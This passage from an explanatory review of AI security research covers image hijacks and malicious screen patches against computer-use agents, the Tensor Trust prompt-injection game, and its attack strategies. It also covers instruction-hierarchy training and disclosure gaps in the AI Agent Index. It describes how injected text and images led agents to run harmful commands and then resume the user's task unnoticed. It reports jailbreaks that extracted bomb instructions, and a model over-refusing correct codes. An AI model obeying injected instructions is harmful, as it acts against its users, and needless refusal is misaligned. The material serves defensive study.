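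That can still do harm. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures and asked models to moderate them. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help. But these alterations would not make the holiday-town assistant send an email its user had not requested.

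There has been little progress since 2023 in using images to give instructions to unfamiliar models. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried two existing attacks that build an image on open models and transfer it to others. Neither ever produced the intended harmful outputs, on open or commercial models. They suggest that one possible reason is the number of possible outputs. An imprecise attack may be enough to change the label a classifier chooses from a list of ten, but a VLM has vastly more possible replies, and one wrong character can make a command useless.

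Chen and colleagues also compare earlier attacks against four requirements for a practical one. They say *Image Hijacks* meets three: it used realistic user requests, changed only the image and produced exact outputs. It fails the fourth because it does not work on models whose parameters the attacker lacks. However, the team got current commercial models to follow instructions written as readable text in an image. A product can therefore be protected from hidden hijacks because they don't transfer to its model, but still be vulnerable to readable instructions.

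Researchers still use the idea of an image hijack, even though the original images are tied to old models. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) studies how to extract private documents from systems that search a database before they answer. It credits Bailey and colleagues with formalising image hijacks, puts its own instructions in an image, and treats that method as established. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) addresses context transfer with a method for making one image force a chosen reply to many different questions.

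### Agents that read the screen

The personal assistant in the 2023 paper was hypothetical, but agents that control a computer now exist, and many work from screenshots. An attacker who posts a picture online cannot choose what else is on the screen or what the user has asked for.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested image hijacks, which they call malicious image patches, on unfamiliar models and on agents that use a computer. They place Bailey's earlier work at the intersection of attacks on VLMs and attacks on agents. Their patch covered about a seventh of the screen and appeared either in the desktop background or in a social media post. They designed it to make an agent running on Windows write a command that would exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website.

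A patch built on a single screen and a single request often worked with other requests but never on another screen. The team then built patches on 12 requests and 12 screens together. These patches worked every time on requests and screens not used to build them when the agent was set to choose its most likely output. They worked between 75% and 90% of the time when the agent's choices were more random.

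Other changes weakened the patches more. The agent relied on separate software to label the buttons and text on the screen. When the team replaced it with different software, success rates fell to between 40% and 98%, depending on the patch. When the agent encountered a patch on an unfamiliar screen partway through a task, the success rates were 67% for the memory attack and 42% for the website attack.

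The team built one patch on three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, and it worked at least 92% of the time on each. It failed on a fourth version, a 90-billion-parameter model, even though one of the three was the same model with extra training to follow instructions. Using several models did not make the patch work on a new one, although using varied requests and screens had made patches work in new contexts.

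Aichberger and colleagues argue that the threat is serious anyway, because if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, an attack that worked once in a million times would still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is correct, but people whose agents run on a model that the attacker has would face a high risk from each patch they came across, while everyone else would face little or none.

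### From words to actions

In most of these experiments, an attack succeeds if the model writes the text the attacker wanted. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the agent acted on that text and whether the action changed anything on the computer. They put patches on real web pages they controlled and ran agents based on five open models in isolated environments. Each patch was built using the model it attacked, so the study does not test whether patches transfer to other models.

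The tests combined 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private security key or stopping a service, with two web pages and four harmless user tasks, for a total of 600 cases across the five models.

| Model | Produced the target text | Became an action | Changed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
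| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The fall from 84.5% to 47.0% has at least two causes. One is that the software around a model accepts commands only in a certain format, and some models wrapped the target text in explanations or produced broken fragments. Another is that Liu and colleagues measured the target text on saved screenshots but measured actions as the agent used a live page, where the browser's rendering, cropping and compression could disturb the patch. This drop therefore does not show how much protection the format check gives by itself.

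The fall from 47.0% to 20.3% happened after the software had accepted the command. An agent might type into the wrong window, carry out steps in the wrong order or lack permission for the action. UI-TARS wrote the target text every time but never changed the computer, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself.

A success rate based only on text would therefore have overstated the damage in this study about fourfold. The results for the 2023 leak attack may also overstate the damage, because Bailey and colleagues tested it without a working assistant to send the email. Yet much of the drop comes from agents being clumsy, and little from their recognising an attack. A more capable agent might carry out a malicious command more reliably, although the larger Qwen model was much less vulnerable than the smaller one.

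The 20.3% figure might not hold elsewhere. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, which was also the first step of every attack. If an agent were only summarising a page, the attack would also have to make it open a terminal. The patches also depended heavily on their position. In a separate check, one patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts in its original position and in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions. Bailey's moving patches avoided this problem only by being much larger.

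In some successful cases, the agent ran the malicious command and then went back to the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would have had no reason to suspect anything.

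## What did Tensor Trust and the AI Agent Index find about AI systems in use?

Prompt injections are ordinary text, so anyone who can send text to an AI product can try one without access to the model's parameters. Sam Toyer led a team, including Bailey, that collected these attacks through Tensor Trust, an online game about guarding pretend bank accounts. For the AI Agent Index, Bailey and others recorded what developers disclose about their products, including how they test them.

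### One round of the game

A round of Tensor Trust goes like this:

1. The defender chooses a secret access code and writes two instructions for a language model, one to go before a visitor's text and one to go after it. They tell the model to reply "access granted" to the right code and to turn away everything else.
2. The game puts the code between the two instructions, and accepts the defence only if the model replies "access granted".
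3. An attacker, who can see neither the code nor the instructions, submits a text. The game puts it where the code would go.
4. The attacker reads the model's reply. If it consists of "access granted" and nothing else, the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the defender's money. If not, the defender earns a small reward.

If the game had no access code, a defender could win by making the model refuse everyone. Toyer and colleagues wanted the game to resemble real applications, which must stay useful to honest users.

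An attacker can gain access in two ways, which the team calls prompt hijacking and prompt extraction. In prompt hijacking, the attacker overrides the instructions so that the model grants access without the code. This involves only text, unlike an image hijack. In prompt extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal the code and then types it in. Extraction often worked because many defenders had written the code into their own instructions.

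### What is in the dataset?

The final Tensor Trust release contains about 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences. Bailey's thesis and the first preprint give an earlier count of about 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences.

Of the recorded Tensor Trust attacks, 415,644 were against other players, according to *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). In the rest, players were trying out texts on their own defence or in a practice area. Fewer than half of the saved defences, 53,974, went into use. Of the attacks on other players, 7.9% succeeded. This rate is a poor measure of the models' robustness because it mixes careful attacks with idle guesses, and weak defences with strong ones.

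Players could read every attack on their own account, and they used what they read both to attack others and to repair their defences. Of the attacks that broke their defence, they used 10.0% against somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had not reached them. Among players who came back within a week of a break-in, 78% changed their defence, and close variants of the attack then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other defenders. An AI company that publishes the full text of attacks on its products could expect both effects, although players in a game have more reason to attack strangers than most customers do.

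### Two benchmarks and their scores

The team built one benchmark for hijacking, with 775 examples, and one for extraction, with 569. Each example pairs one player's defence with another's attack. The team matched good defences with promising attacks at random, kept the pairs in which the attack beat at least two of three reference models, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. All the material came from the first 127,000 attacks, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model in the game.

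Each benchmark measures the share of attacks that the model resists and the share of defences for which it still grants access when given the right code.

| Model | Resisted hijacking | Accepted right code | Resisted extraction | Accepted right code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (reference) | 18.4% | 89.2% | 12.3% | 91.1% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 (reference) | 45.9% | 77.6% | 42.1% | 81.8% |
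| PaLM 2 (reference) | 10.2% | 89.3% | 12.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% |
| Claude 2 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 49.4% | 27.2% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Code Llama, 34B | 41.1% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 69.6% |

The team selected attacks that had succeeded against the reference models, so those models were bound to do badly. GPT-4 did best by a wide margin but still revealed the code in almost a third of the extraction examples.

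The second score is needed because a model can resist hijacking by refusing too often. The smallest Llama model ranked second at resisting hijacking, but it refused so much that it accepted the correct code less than a fifth of the time. It once rejected a correct code, saying it would be unethical to deny somebody access over something as personal as a password. The largest Llama followed instructions better but leaked more, partly because its long, helpful refusals revealed parts of the defence.

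A third, smaller test measures whether a model can recognise when another model's reply leaks the code, including through a hint or a translation. GPT-4 was right 90.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 56.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Why did the attacks work?

Toyer and colleagues used software to group 3,912 successful attacks by their wording and identified 16 strategies. In the largest group, with 374 attacks, attackers simply asked or ordered the model to hand over what they wanted.

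Other strategies relied on the model's inability to tell the designer's instructions from an attacker's text. Some attacks claimed that the earlier instructions were ambiguous or out of date, or added filler to make those instructions look unrelated. Developers can label text as coming from the application's designer or from a user, but changing these labels made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Players also disguised the request, since a model that would not state the code might reveal it in a story, in a program or while playing a character.

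Some weaknesses were specific to one model or to the software around it. Players found a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat and that often made it ignore the defender's instructions. They also found text that caused errors in the service delivering the model's replies, which even a perfectly robust model would not have prevented.

### From the game to real products

The team adapted three attacks to make ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard tell a joke about Kim Jong Un, which the chatbots refused to do when asked directly. Across ten phrasings of the request, one attack worked reliably on all three chatbots. The other two did no better than irrelevant text. With extra work by hand, the team also got bomb-making instructions from Bing Chat and from the writing assistant Notion AI. They told the companies about the attacks before publishing.

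These attacks were jailbreaks, since they had to overcome the chatbots' own training. When the team looked for applications that were open to prompt injection, they found that they could usually override the designer's instructions with little effort, without needing the players' cleverer strategies. This is a worse result for the products than if those strategies had been needed and had worked, although the team reports the finding as an impression and gives no count.

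### Teaching models whose instructions come first

Researchers have since used Tensor Trust mainly to test models trained to rank instructions by their source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which cites the game's attacks among its examples. They compare a language model to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. In their scheme, the designer's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything on a web page or in an email.

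They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow both higher- and lower-ranked instructions when the two were compatible, as when a user asks a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish. When the two conflicted, they generally trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The model became much harder to attack, even with jailbreaks, which they had left out of training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

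Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule. Toyer, by then at OpenAI, is one of the co-authors.

$$A_k = A_{k-1} \cap S_k \quad \text{(or just } A_{k-1} \text{, when the two sets have no reply in common)}$$

Here $A_{k-1}$ is the set of replies that the higher-ranked instructions still allow, $S_k$ is the set that satisfies the instructions at the next level down, and $A_k$ is the set that remains after both are considered. The model chooses among replies that satisfy both levels, or ignores the lower level if there are none. In Tensor Trust, if a defender allows only "access denied" for a wrong code and an attacker without the right code demands "access granted", no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore the attacker.

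Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small commercial model, against a second model that kept revising its attacks. On Tensor Trust, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 86% to 94% when the defence was in the highest-ranked message, and from 76% to 91% when it was one level down. On a harmless version, in which the instructions allow the model to do what the user asks, its score barely changed, from 91% to 90%, so it had not simply learned to refuse. But some of the training tasks involved passwords and PINs, which makes Tensor Trust a fairly easy test of whether the training carries over to new situations.

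Other high scores deserve more suspicion. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that an unmodified Llama 3.1 resisted only 25.8% of the hijacking attacks and 16.7% of the extraction attacks. With further training, one version reached about 91%, largely by refusing almost anything that looked unsafe. The study used only the attacks and did not check whether the right code still worked, a test on which the smallest Llama 2 had scored poorly.

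### How well do commercial models resist now?

OpenAI's published results from 2026 show large improvements, but they come from very different tests.

| Test | Model | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, defence in the highest-ranked message | GPT-5-Mini after training | Fixed attacks that fail | 94% |
| Paid human attackers, per attempt | GPT-5-Mini after training | Single attempts that succeed | 0.4% |
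| Paid human attackers, per task | GPT-5-Mini after training | Tasks on which the attacker eventually succeeds | 11.7% |
| Automated attacks typed into the chat | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeed | About 0.05% |

The two rows on human attackers describe the same experiment. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts, and they made about 52 attempts per task. Roughly one persistent attacker in nine can therefore still succeed against a model that resists 99.6% of attempts. Before the extra training, attackers had succeeded on 36.2% of tasks. When a second copy of the trained model checked the model's replies, they succeeded on 7.1%.

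The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an August 2026 update to its system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI generated the attacks with its own automated attacker, and success rates were higher when attacks reached the model through tools or outside content. A stranger would reach the holiday-town assistant the same way. Even at a success rate of 0.05%, an automated attacker making 2,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent.

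A model can also resist every attack in a fixed set and still be vulnerable to others. On OpenAI's internal set, which includes attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, GPT-5-Mini improved from resisting 44% of attacks to resisting all of them. But when Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the improved version, using their own training tasks, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

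OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's or Google's, because each developer chooses its own attacks, number of attempts and definition of success. Tensor Trust contains only text, so a good score on it is no evidence that a model can resist instructions placed in an image.

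### What the AI Agent Index records

The AI Agent Index covers finished products, including the tools and permissions a company has added to another developer's model. Leon Staufer led the second edition, which describes products as of 31 December 2025. Bailey helped fill in the entries.

Staufer and colleagues chose 30 products from 95 candidates. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in the world through its tools and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Finally, it had to be important, as shown by heavy public interest or by a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. The 30 products were 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or computer, and 13 platforms for automating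 business tasks.

For each product, the team recorded 45 items, from the underlying model to whether a user can stop the agent midway. They relied on public information and did not test the agents. A second researcher checked every entry. The developers then had four weeks to send corrections. About 23% replied, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Developers' disclosures had the largest gaps on safety. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The team found no information about outside testing for 23 agents, and documented it for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Some disclosures had too little detail to be useful. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its system, but gives no methods or results.

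Only four products had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Seven had documented defences against prompt injection. Security researchers had already reported prompt-injection weaknesses in two of the five browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet, which could treat text on a malicious web page as a command.

The first edition, from February 2025, had similar findings. Casper and colleagues reported that 13 of 67 systems had a published safety policy and fewer than 10% had disclosed an outside safety evaluation. In the second edition, 15 of 30 systems referred to a safety framework and three (10%) had documented outside testing. Published policies probably became more common largely because the first edition included many agents from university groups, while the second concentrated on large companies. Outside testing remained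 rare, which is more telling because these companies could easily afford it.

### Does missing information mean missing safety work?

A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers, so Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They also warn that they searched only in English and Mandarin, that their criteria favour well-known products and exclude specialised ones, and that their entries may contain mistakes.

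The AI Agent Index shows that customers, regulators and outside researchers had no published safety test results to check for 25 agents, several of which share a developer. The developers may still have run tests without publishing the results, but the lack of published results is more relevant to the third-party auditing that Bailey and colleagues called for in 2023. The low response from developers makes an innocent oversight less likely, though busy companies ignore many emails from academics.

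Some outsiders can now see more than the public can. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to its own employees'. In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work as embedded assessors. Both companies keep some power to redact what these outsiders publish. The two companies already disclosed more than most, and the arrangements reveal little about products that other businesses build on their models.
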